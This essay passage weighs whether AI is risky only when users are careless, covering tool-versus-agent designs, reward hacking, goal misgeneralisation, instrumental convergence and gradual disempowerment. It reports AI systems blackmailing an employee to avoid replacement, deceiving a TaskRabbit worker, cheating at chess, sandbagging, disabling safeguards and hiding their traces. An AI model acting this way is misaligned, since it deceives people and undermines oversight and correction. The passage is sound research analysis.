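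But they don't think the old methods will be enough. They consider the control of more capable agents an unsolved problem, and think keeping up will require research, usable products and changes in how the companies are organised. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

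Their admission about development and testing weakens the argument from slow adoption. The break-in happened before any hospital, bank or ordinary customer had adopted the system involved, so their caution could not have prevented it, and the defences that mattered were inside OpenAI. Even if medicine takes decades to adopt a model, that delay does not protect other organisations on the internet while the developer is still building and testing it.

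In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) goes further than Kapoor and Narayanan and blames credulous commentators for the alarm. He writes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which were following a logical pathway to an outside server. He may well be right about the restrictions, but a sword or a calculator doesn't need restrictions to keep it out of other companies' systems. If careful people must restrict a system before they can safely give it a task, its safety doesn't depend mainly on the good intentions of whoever sets the task.

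Kapoor and Narayanan still find support in these events for what they call the continuity hypothesis, the idea that dangerous behaviour shows up while it is still fairly harmless. The agents hid their traces badly, did no serious harm by the essay's standards, and provoked a fierce public reaction. That is better than a catastrophe without warning, but it is limited evidence because people only catch the agents that hide badly. To know how many hid well, investigators would have to search the records of agents that nobody suspected.

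### Building tools on purpose

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by not building agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent (Karnofsky, 2012). The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that his colleagues had not yet answered the point in clear writing.

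Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step procedures. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays the result in a form that people can understand, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for instance, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anybody, because its instructions don't include maximising anything in the world. He thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in almost all software, and that even a very advanced AI could run in this "tool mode".

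In the invoice example, the tool version prepares a list of payments and the bookkeeper sends them. That removes some dangers, because she has a chance to notice a forged bill before the money leaves. The forum discussion *Tools versus agents* includes a more extreme example, in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and it produces two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases. The person can reject the first plan.

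Real plans are seldom labeled this clearly. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern cites the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or make a suggestion look as attractive as possible. The bookkeeper can reject a payment only if the list shows what is wrong with it. As plans become longer and more technical, she depends more on the system's account of them.

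In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler similarly argued that companies could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing another program. Some services could help develop new ones. Nobody would need to combine them into a single agent with long-term goals. In the invoice example, one service would read bills, another would compare them with orders and a third would look for fraud. None would have the job of keeping suppliers happy by any means available.

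Drexler did not claim that agents were harmless or that nobody would build them. A comment on a later post of his, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes his remark that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". A practical difficulty is that someone has to pass work between these services, and a company that no longer wants to do this can give the job to an AI agent.

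*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as the chance that a drug causes liver damage. Developers would train the system to explain events correctly, without rewarding it for getting results in the world.

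Even a system that only predicts can affect events. A forecast that one party will win an election may persuade the other party's supporters to stay at home. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking questions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence, so that it has no reason to make its own forecasts come true. They also argue that more computing power would make their system safer, because its training has a single best solution and extra computation would bring it closer to that. They say the evidence suggests that more computing power makes today's systems less safe.

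The Scientist AI has three proposed uses: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and supervising agents. As a supervisor, it would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. Suppose the limit is one in ten thousand, and an agent takes ten thousand actions, each with an independent probability of harm just below the limit. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, so people would need a limit for the whole task as well as for each action.

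The proposal was only a research plan in 2025. It also lends little support to the claim that AI is safe if used right. Bengio and colleagues want a different kind of AI because they think ordinary training can produce agents that deceive people and preserve themselves. If they are right, developers would have to build a Scientist AI, because a user cannot turn such an agent into one by giving it sensible instructions.

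### Why agents may win

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, is the best-known argument against relying on tool AIs. Gwern argues that buyers and developers will keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful and, in the end, more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one slow step limits a whole process. If a person's part takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose the bookkeeper and a drafting assistant together need ten minutes for each invoice, and her checks take six of them. A perfect, instantaneous assistant would save four minutes, so the office would handle invoices about 1.7 times as fast. To go any faster, her employer would have to shorten her checks or drop them. As the software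 gets faster, her checks take up a larger share of the total time, so the temptation to cut them grows.

People may also come to contribute little to work they do with AI. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players used chess programs as assistants. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested, and from about 2007 losses increasingly came from human errors, including slips of the mouse. Chess favours machines because its rules are fixed and the winner is clear. People may remain useful for much longer in work such as bookkeeping, where they may know something the program doesn't, such as that a supplier has just gone bankrupt.

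The other half of the argument is that being able to act can make a system more intelligent. An agent can choose what to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem, and these choices help it learn. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent that only answers questions is a tool. As Gwern acknowledges, this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent at a bank could make expensive mistakes while learning this.

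Language models also learned much of what they know by predicting existing text, without acting in the world, which suggests that a system can learn a lot passively. But Gwern argues that developers cannot be sure of getting a tool just by training a system to predict. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learned only by predicting text, yet it could imitate agents surprisingly well.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that engineers can't make AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven systems. This claim about training is independent of Gwern's economic argument that customers might ask for an agent even if developers could build a perfect tool.

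Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, also looks less reassuring at scale. It only displays routes, but millions of drivers follow them. If each driver takes the route that looks quickest, they can all end up slower than if they had spread out, even though none of them has misused the app. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse.

### What developers download

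People can check Gwern's economic prediction. If it is right, buyers should move from systems that read and advise to systems that act. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has produced some of the best evidence so far. He studied "agent tools" (unrelated to Karnofsky's tool AI), which are functions that an agent can call, for example to search a database or send an email. An agent with more of these functions can act in more ways.

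Most large developers support a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents connect to outside software through small programs called servers. Stein searched public collections for servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and mistakes left 19,388 servers with 177,436 agent tools. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people each classified 100 tools, and they agreed with the model about four times in five. Stein then obtained monthly download figures for the 3,854 servers he could match to two large software registries.

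| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads among those from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

General-purpose tools let an agent work in open environments, for example by controlling a web browser, and almost all downloads of them were of tools that can act. The shift toward action is clearest in downloads, since perception tools still made up about half of the agent tools that developers had published, and action tools only 36%. Downloads of tools for reading and advice also grew many times over, even as their share shrank, because total downloads rose from about 80,000 a month to 14 million in just over a year.

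These figures support the economic half of Gwern's argument, with large reservations. Stein counted downloads and could not see whether anyone used the functions afterwards. He treated one download of a server as one use of everything in it. Software and IT work accounted for 90% of server downloads, so the data mostly show what programmers were trying out. Because everyone in the sample was already connecting AI to other software, the study cannot show how many people chose a plain chatbot instead. It also doesn't test Gwern's claim about intelligence.

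People can also supervise an agent that has action tools. Depending on the agent's settings, the same browser function can run freely or wait for a person's approval. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68% restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Many companies apparently want systems that act but are not ready to let them work unsupervised for long.

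The study also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Most action tools supported work of middling importance, such as editing files, and the medical ones processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. Finance was the exception, with far more action tools than expected given its high stakes. The number of payment servers rose from 47 to 1,578 in thirteen months, which is faster than expected for a technology that takes decades to reach dangerous work, although publishing a server is much easier than persuading a bank to rely on one.

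Human approval is also easier to arrange for a narrow function than for a general one. A function that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, and a company can block it or require a signature. A browser can fetch a necessary file or malware, so someone has to check what the agent does with it each time, and Stein warns that this review becomes arduous as such functions spread. The company with the invoices can still let its AI prepare payments and have the bookkeeper approve them, but it then has to pay for the time she spends checking, a cost that a competitor can avoid by skipping the checks.

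## Arguments that capable AI is risky whatever its users intend

There are four main arguments that capable AI is dangerous even if its users are careful and well-meaning. Developers can only train a system on something they can measure, and the measure may not match what people want. The system may learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Whatever its goal is, it may have reasons to keep running and to gather resources. Finally, competition may push companies to hand more and more decisions to AI, even if every system does exactly what its user asks. Critics dispute premises of each argument.

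### Imperfect measures

Developers cannot directly score an AI system on whether it does what people want, so they score something they can count or rate instead. For the agent that pays invoices, that might be the number of discrepancies it clears or the marks bookkeepers give its reports. These measures usually rise when the work improves, but they contain errors. An agent can clear a discrepancy by writing it off, and a bookkeeper may give high marks to a confident report that is wrong. Training favours whatever scores well, which includes bad work that the measure overrates as well as good work.

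For example, suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent, each with a true value *V* that nobody can see. These values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the versions lie between −1 and 1. The developer sees only a score, *S* = *V* + *E*, where the error *E* follows the same distribution and is independent of *V*. The developer keeps the version with the highest score.

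Scores vary more than true values because each score combines a true value, *V*, with an error, *E*. The standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Because *V* and *E* vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average, and the winner's true value is only about 1.8. A developer who could see *V* would have found a version worth about 2.5.

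This is disappointing but not dangerous, because the winner is still far better than average and searching harder still helps. The best of 10,000 versions scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7, so the developer overestimates it by more than before but also gets a better version.

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, though still rare. Wealth has a heavy tail, but height does not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. As a simple stand-in for a heavy tail, suppose that one version in 10,000 exploits a fault in the scoring program that adds 20 points to its score. The chance that at least one version does so is about 1% among 100 versions and 63% among 10,000. A version that exploits the fault almost always wins, although on average it is little better than one picked at random. Testing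 10,000 versions instead of 100 therefore lowers the expected value of the winner from about 1.8 to about 1.1.

Mathematicians have studied this effect as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak version of the law when the errors follow a bell curve. When they follow a power law, a kind of heavy tail, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, in which case pushing the score higher does damage. Simple models, like the example above, assume that errors are independent of true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. It finds that the nature of the effect stays the same when both the goal and the errors have thin tails, and it constructs a case with heavy-tailed errors in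 which over-optimisation still occurs.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure stood for. A loophole in the scoring is the sort of rare, very large error that does the damage in the example. Doing the task properly might raise a score by a few points, whereas the loophole earns full marks, and once a system has found it, training makes the system more likely to use it again. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives two examples from simple systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of part of the red brick, so it tipped the brick up instead.

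Stuart Russell's more drastic illustration, which Thorstad quotes, is a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living human tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad thinks such stories assume an implausibly primitive machine. Language models understand a good deal about morality and what people mean, so developers don't have to write the goal as a bare formula. When he gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

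This objection is strong against the cancer story, where the faulty measure is the request itself. It is weaker against reward hacking in training, because a system can correctly identify what people want and still have a habit of doing whatever scored well. A model's account of what it would do is also poor evidence of what it does when a real task has a loophole, so that question needs experiments.

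A more serious problem for the pessimists is that the version that exploits the fault in this calculation is useless, not harmful. A catastrophe requires the further assumption that the highest-scoring behaviour actively harms people. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a worst case in which the expected result becomes worse without limit even though the errors average zero, but only by assuming that the tail of the errors is longer at some true values than at others. Whether real training meets that condition is an empirical question. Developers can also stop training early, compare several measures and close loopholes when they find them. Users can do none of this, because training has already shaped the system's behaviour by the time they receive it.

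### Goals learned wrongly

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward perfectly measures what its designers want. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes the best-known demonstration, which used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, as intended, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still headed for the end of the level.

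Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the training could favour one goal over the other. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that produces good results in training but bad ones in new situations. The agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place.

Thorstad describes two similar cases. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and when there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, so it chopped as fast as possible. When it was moved somewhere with fewer trees, it cut down whole forests.

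The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose an agent is trained on the records of a company whose suppliers never send a bill twice. In those records, "pay every bill that arrives" and "pay what the company owes" have identical results. During the agent's first month at another company, a supplier sends a duplicate by mistake and the agent pays both bills. It could easily have spotted the duplicate, but its training had not taught it to avoid paying one. The bookkeeper had given a sensible instruction, and months of good work had given her no reason to expect trouble.

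The strongest objection is that these agents were very simple and their training very narrow. Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems become more capable and encounter a wider range of situations, much as it does in people. A model that has read about nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He accepts that systems will sometimes generalise badly and that people will miss some cases, but points out that no known example comes close to a goal that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

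Thorstad is probably right about any ambiguity that developers can foresee. If they move the coin around in training, running to the end no longer earns the reward. But they can't train a system for every situation. Nobody will let an untested system run a real bank, and a capable system may be able to tell a test from real use. Thorstad is also responding to the claim that AI threatens humanity, which is more dramatic than the claim at issue here. A double payment is a much smaller harm, but it can happen without a malicious or careless user.

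### Reasons to stay switched on

A slightly wrong goal would be a small problem if people could always switch the system off and correct it. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that Field asked experts about, is the main reason to doubt that they could. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom kept the idea but found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People fill out their tax returns without any urge to, for example, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of almost anything else they want.

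Bostrom's argument has two premises. The first is that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction and planning, can go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. The second is that some steps help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to take them. For example, an agent that counts sand has a reason to stay in existence, because then it can keep counting. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since an agent with a different goal would not count the sand. Russell's version of the point about survival, as quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly notes that staying alive in an Atari game helps a program whether it is trying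 to finish the game or only to satisfy its curiosity.

In a simple example, an agent can reach any of three outcomes, A, B or C, if it stays on, and only one, D, if it is off. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of getting the highest reward. Staying on is optimal if the best outcome is A, B or C, which has a probability of 3/4. If 99 outcomes required the agent to be on and one required it to be off, the probability would be 99%. Staying on can be optimal even if the agent doesn't value its own existence, because most of the outcomes it might value require it to be on.

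*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves much more general theorems of this kind, for agents that make long series of choices. Instead of assuming a particular distribution, the paper takes any set of rewards and considers all the ways of shuffling them among the outcomes. In the toy case, four different rewards can go to four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on D in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18, which again gives 3/4.

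Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given position as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the possible rewards. An agent that is switched off has little power because it can't reach any other position. They also suggest that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad points out that this is a conjecture, not one of their theorems.

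### Objections to the counting argument

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop advanced technology.

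Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. He proves that, for any two complete plans, the desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is consistent with the figure of 3/4. In the toy case, A, B and C each beat D half the time, and staying on does better than that only because it keeps all three open. Gallow accepts this reasoning and finds the same bias in a game where an agent can take today's prize or wait for other prizes. He also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

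Gallow denies that a bias towards having more choices amounts to a bias towards survival or power. In his counterexample, an agent can stop and stay alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with randomly chosen desires is much more likely to play. The game is contrived, since staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, but it shows that the mathematics alone doesn't imply a bias towards survival. Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

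Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the toy case had five ways of being off instead of one, five of its eight outcomes would count as off, and staying on would be optimal with a probability of only 3/8. If this reasoning is correct, developers could make agents safe by adding more kinds of sleep. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would treat all five as the same, then counting outcomes was never a good way to predict behaviour. A defender could reply that the futures open to a running agent really do differ, while five kinds of sleep differ only in name. This is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents care about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such an assumption.

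The most important objection for real systems is that training doesn't draw goals at random. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it, because his upbringing didn't produce his values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of possible criminal value sets without making him more likely to have one. Developers also select strongly for systems that follow instructions, so counting all possible goals is a poor way to predict the goals they will get.

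### What survives the objections

Some replies accept that training matters. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár assumed that an agent ends up with one of the goals that fit its training rewards. Under some simplifying assumptions, they found that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, because many different goals fit the same training, as in CoinRun. The calculation still treats the agent's goal as chosen more or less at random, but only from the goals that fit its training. The number of such goals presumably depends on how broad the training was.

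Developers might also try to train the tendency away by penalising any attempt to gain power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that the penalties might instead teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching, because power often helps it get results that earn rewards.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to derive an agent's incentive to avoid human override without assuming any distribution over goals. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction. In an online discussion, Gallow defended his assumption that an agent's desires are random, saying that anyone who objects to it should explain what other distribution makes power-seeking likely.

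In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that ignorance about an AI's goals is itself a reason for alarm. They compare it to learning that superintelligent aliens, able to enslave or destroy humanity, are on their way to Earth. Even if every argument about what the aliens want were flawed, few people would feel safe. The comparison fits a system whose developers know nothing about its goals better than one they have trained and tested extensively, though how much they have learned from that testing is part of the dispute.

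Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far an agent would go. Thorstad admits that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that countries seek power without obliterating every competitor. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions what it means for a step to promote a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his view, one has to compare extreme power with moderate power, and for most goals the extra power doesn't help.

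Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. A goal like "have fun tonight" takes little power to achieve, but "maximise pleasure" has no limit in space or time, so more resources always help. They expect companies to build systems with such open-ended goals because those systems would be useful. They concede that an agent with limited goals, or one that acts on a collection of habits without planning, might be misaligned but much less likely to attempt a takeover.

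Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He proves that agents with nearly any goal find more power attractive in some situations, but also that no single ranking of options by power can predict their choices in all situations. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of its choice and leave the others equally likely, or raise the chance of one of its choice to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. If it likes every outcome but one, it should rule out the bad one, which raises its chance of success from 5/6 to 1. If it likes only one outcome, it should make that one more likely, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Predicting which option it will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goal.

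Tarsney thinks it is easier to predict what an agent will do when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That would tempt most agents, unless they are already doing very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. The thesis might reveal relatively little about what AI agents will do in a world full of strong rivals, where trying for power is risky.

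The figure of 3/4 describes an agent whose goals we know nothing about. We know more than that about a well-trained system, so the figure is not a forecast for any real system. The counting argument is more useful for showing how a different failure could get worse. If a bad measure or narrow training has given a system the wrong goal, and the system plans ahead, it may have reasons to resist the correction that people were relying on.

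### Competition between well-meaning people

The competitor that saves money by skipping the bookkeeper's checks poses a problem that better training wouldn't solve. Suppose two firms must each decide whether to keep people checking their AI's decisions or let the AI decide alone. The table gives invented yearly profits, in millions.

| | Firm B keeps human checks | Firm B lets AI decide |
|---|---|---|
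| Firm A keeps human checks | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| Firm A lets AI decide | A 12, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

Suppose two firms use AI, and each earns 10 if both check its work. If only one firm drops its checks, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both drop them, each earns 7. Each firm earns more by dropping its checks whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 instead of 10. Competition makes them pass the savings on to customers, while they still pay for mistakes that nobody catches and lose the staff who could have taken the work back. Each manager may understand this and still be unable to improve the outcome alone.

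In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that existing incentives could gradually reduce people's influence over the economy, government and culture, without any hostile AI or single great advance. Today a government needs workers who pay taxes and soldiers who obey, and a company needs employees and customers, so ordinary people have some influence over both. If AI did most of the work, these institutions could drift away from what people want, and people might eventually be unable to correct them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this alongside another gradual scenario, in which a series of disruptions weakens society's systems until one failure sets off others and the systems collapse together.

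Critics can dispute the numbers in the table. If AI made better decisions than people, both firms might earn 13 by letting it decide, and there would be no trap. People let machines run lifts without losing any control that mattered. A rule can also change the numbers, since any fine above 2 million for dropping the checks makes it more profitable to keep them, whatever the other firm does. That can work for two firms in one country, but two rival armies have no authority above them to impose the fine. Kulveit and colleagues want regulation and international coordination, so they don't think the outcome is inevitable.

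*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled, or if an early disaster led people to take decisions back from AI, the drift might stop well before it became irreversible. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would also leave more time to react. But people have to notice the drift before they can react, and each step may look reasonable by itself. Noticing is also not enough if, as with the two firms, whoever takes decisions back first loses business.

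This argument is probably the strongest challenge to the popular claim, because the result may be bad even if the systems are obedient and their users sensible, as the claim assumes. But it is also the hardest to turn into a forecast, since nobody knows the real numbers for the table.

### When obedience helps the wrong person

Most people who worry about AI having the wrong goals want developers to make systems follow human intentions more reliably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this may reduce misalignment and increase misuse. They mainly discuss artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually every mental ability. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with such a system if it keeps pursuing something else, so making it do what it is told would remove some of the protection other people have.

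Developers' current methods for shaping AI behavior can serve good or bad purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, works the same way whether the raters are nurses or fraudsters. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a variant that uses feedback from a language model, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering, which directly changes patterns inside the network, can make a system more honest or less honest.

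Companies try to prevent misuse by training their systems to refuse harmful requests, but they also train them to be helpful. These aims conflict, and users exploit the conflict with cleverly worded prompts. Anyone who can train the model further can remove many of the refusals cheaply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider a system capable enough to resist misuse on its own initiative. But many safety researchers want systems to accept correction from people, and a system that accepts correction from its owner will also accept it from someone who has stolen the model.

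Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't regard the trade-off as unavoidable, and they call their conclusions about particular methods speculative. Developers could in principle align a system with the interests of everyone it affects, so that obeying a dictator would count as a failure. But someone has to choose whose interests count, and whoever controls the system later can retrain it. A system might also be aligned well enough to prevent a takeover without being obedient enough for the worst kinds of misuse. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack, might reduce misuse without making systems more obedient to bad users.

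So neither side's preferred remedy addresses both dangers. Teaching people to use AI well won't correct a system that has learned the wrong goal. Making systems more obedient doesn't prevent deliberate misuse and may even make it easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect more from measures that reduce both, such as slowing the race between companies, having outsiders assess systems before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, is harder to judge. It lets independent researchers study the model's safety and keeps power from collecting in a few companies, but it also lets anyone retrain the model for any purpose.

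## Laboratory tests of models given harmless instructions

Thorstad only asked GPT-4o what it would do with Russell's cancer goal, whereas laboratory tests examine what a model does. Researchers give a model a task along with imitation email accounts, files or websites, and record each step it takes. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same task can turn out differently when repeated. Researchers therefore run it many times and count the runs in which the model does something harmful.

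The results bear directly on the first of the four statements, that harm requires a malicious or careless user. After a real accident, people can disagree about what the user asked for and whether it was sensible. In a laboratory, the researchers know both because they wrote the instruction. But they also invented the situation, and a badly designed one can make a model look worse than it is.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

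In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 models for what it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, a model worked as an assistant at a fictional company that had given it an objective. It learned from the company's email that an employee who might interfere with that objective was having an affair. Models in this scenario sometimes blackmailed the employee, although nobody had told them to.

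Anthropic also varied the scenario, so that in some versions the company planned to replace the model, in others the model's goal conflicted with the company's, and in others neither was true. Comparing these versions helps to identify what causes the blackmail. Blackmail under threat of replacement is roughly what would be expected from Bostrom's argument, since a model that has been replaced can't pursue its objective. Blackmail without any threat or conflict would need another explanation.

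An explicit prohibition made the behaviour less common, so instructions matter. But few managers in 2025 would have thought to tell a new email assistant not to blackmail anyone, and omitting that instruction was not careless given what a competent person could have known at the time.

The study's weakness is its scenario, which left the model no other way to reach its goal, put it under strong pressure and encouraged unethical behaviour in other ways. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that Anthropic acknowledges this in its supplementary materials. They compare a model to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to be violent in real life.

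This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks the model had secret criminal ambitions, but it is less comforting for the employee. Unlike an actor whose gun fires blanks, an assistant with access to a real mailbox sends real emails, even if it is only continuing a story that resembles a thriller. Whether the model "meant" it doesn't matter for the first statement.

The contrived plot matters much more for estimating how often this would happen in real offices. That frequency depends on how often a comparable situation arises, multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when it does. The test estimates only the second rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of its runs. If one office task in ten million resembles the test, people should expect one case in 20 million tasks. If one task in 10,000 resembles it, they should expect one in 20,000. Nobody knows which is closer, and the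 test's misbehavior rate may also be too high if the scenario closed off harmless options that a real office would have.

### Washoe, Nim and the missing controls

More broadly, Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), think research on "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) repeats the mistakes of people who tried to teach language to apes.

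In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. She signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Other researchers made similar claims for their own apes, until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. In his longest sequence, Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

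A famous story about GPT-4 has some of the same faults. OpenAI's report on the model said it tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind to persuade the worker to help. People who retell this seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse the web itself.

Other experiments lacked a proper comparison. In one study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones.

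Some prompts were also far from harmless. One told the model that nothing mattered except its goal, which it should achieve "at all costs." The model then discovered that its developers wanted something different. If it disabled a safeguard after that, someone who believes AI is safe when used correctly could fairly call the user careless. But managers sometimes write this way too, and they don't expect a human employee to take it literally.

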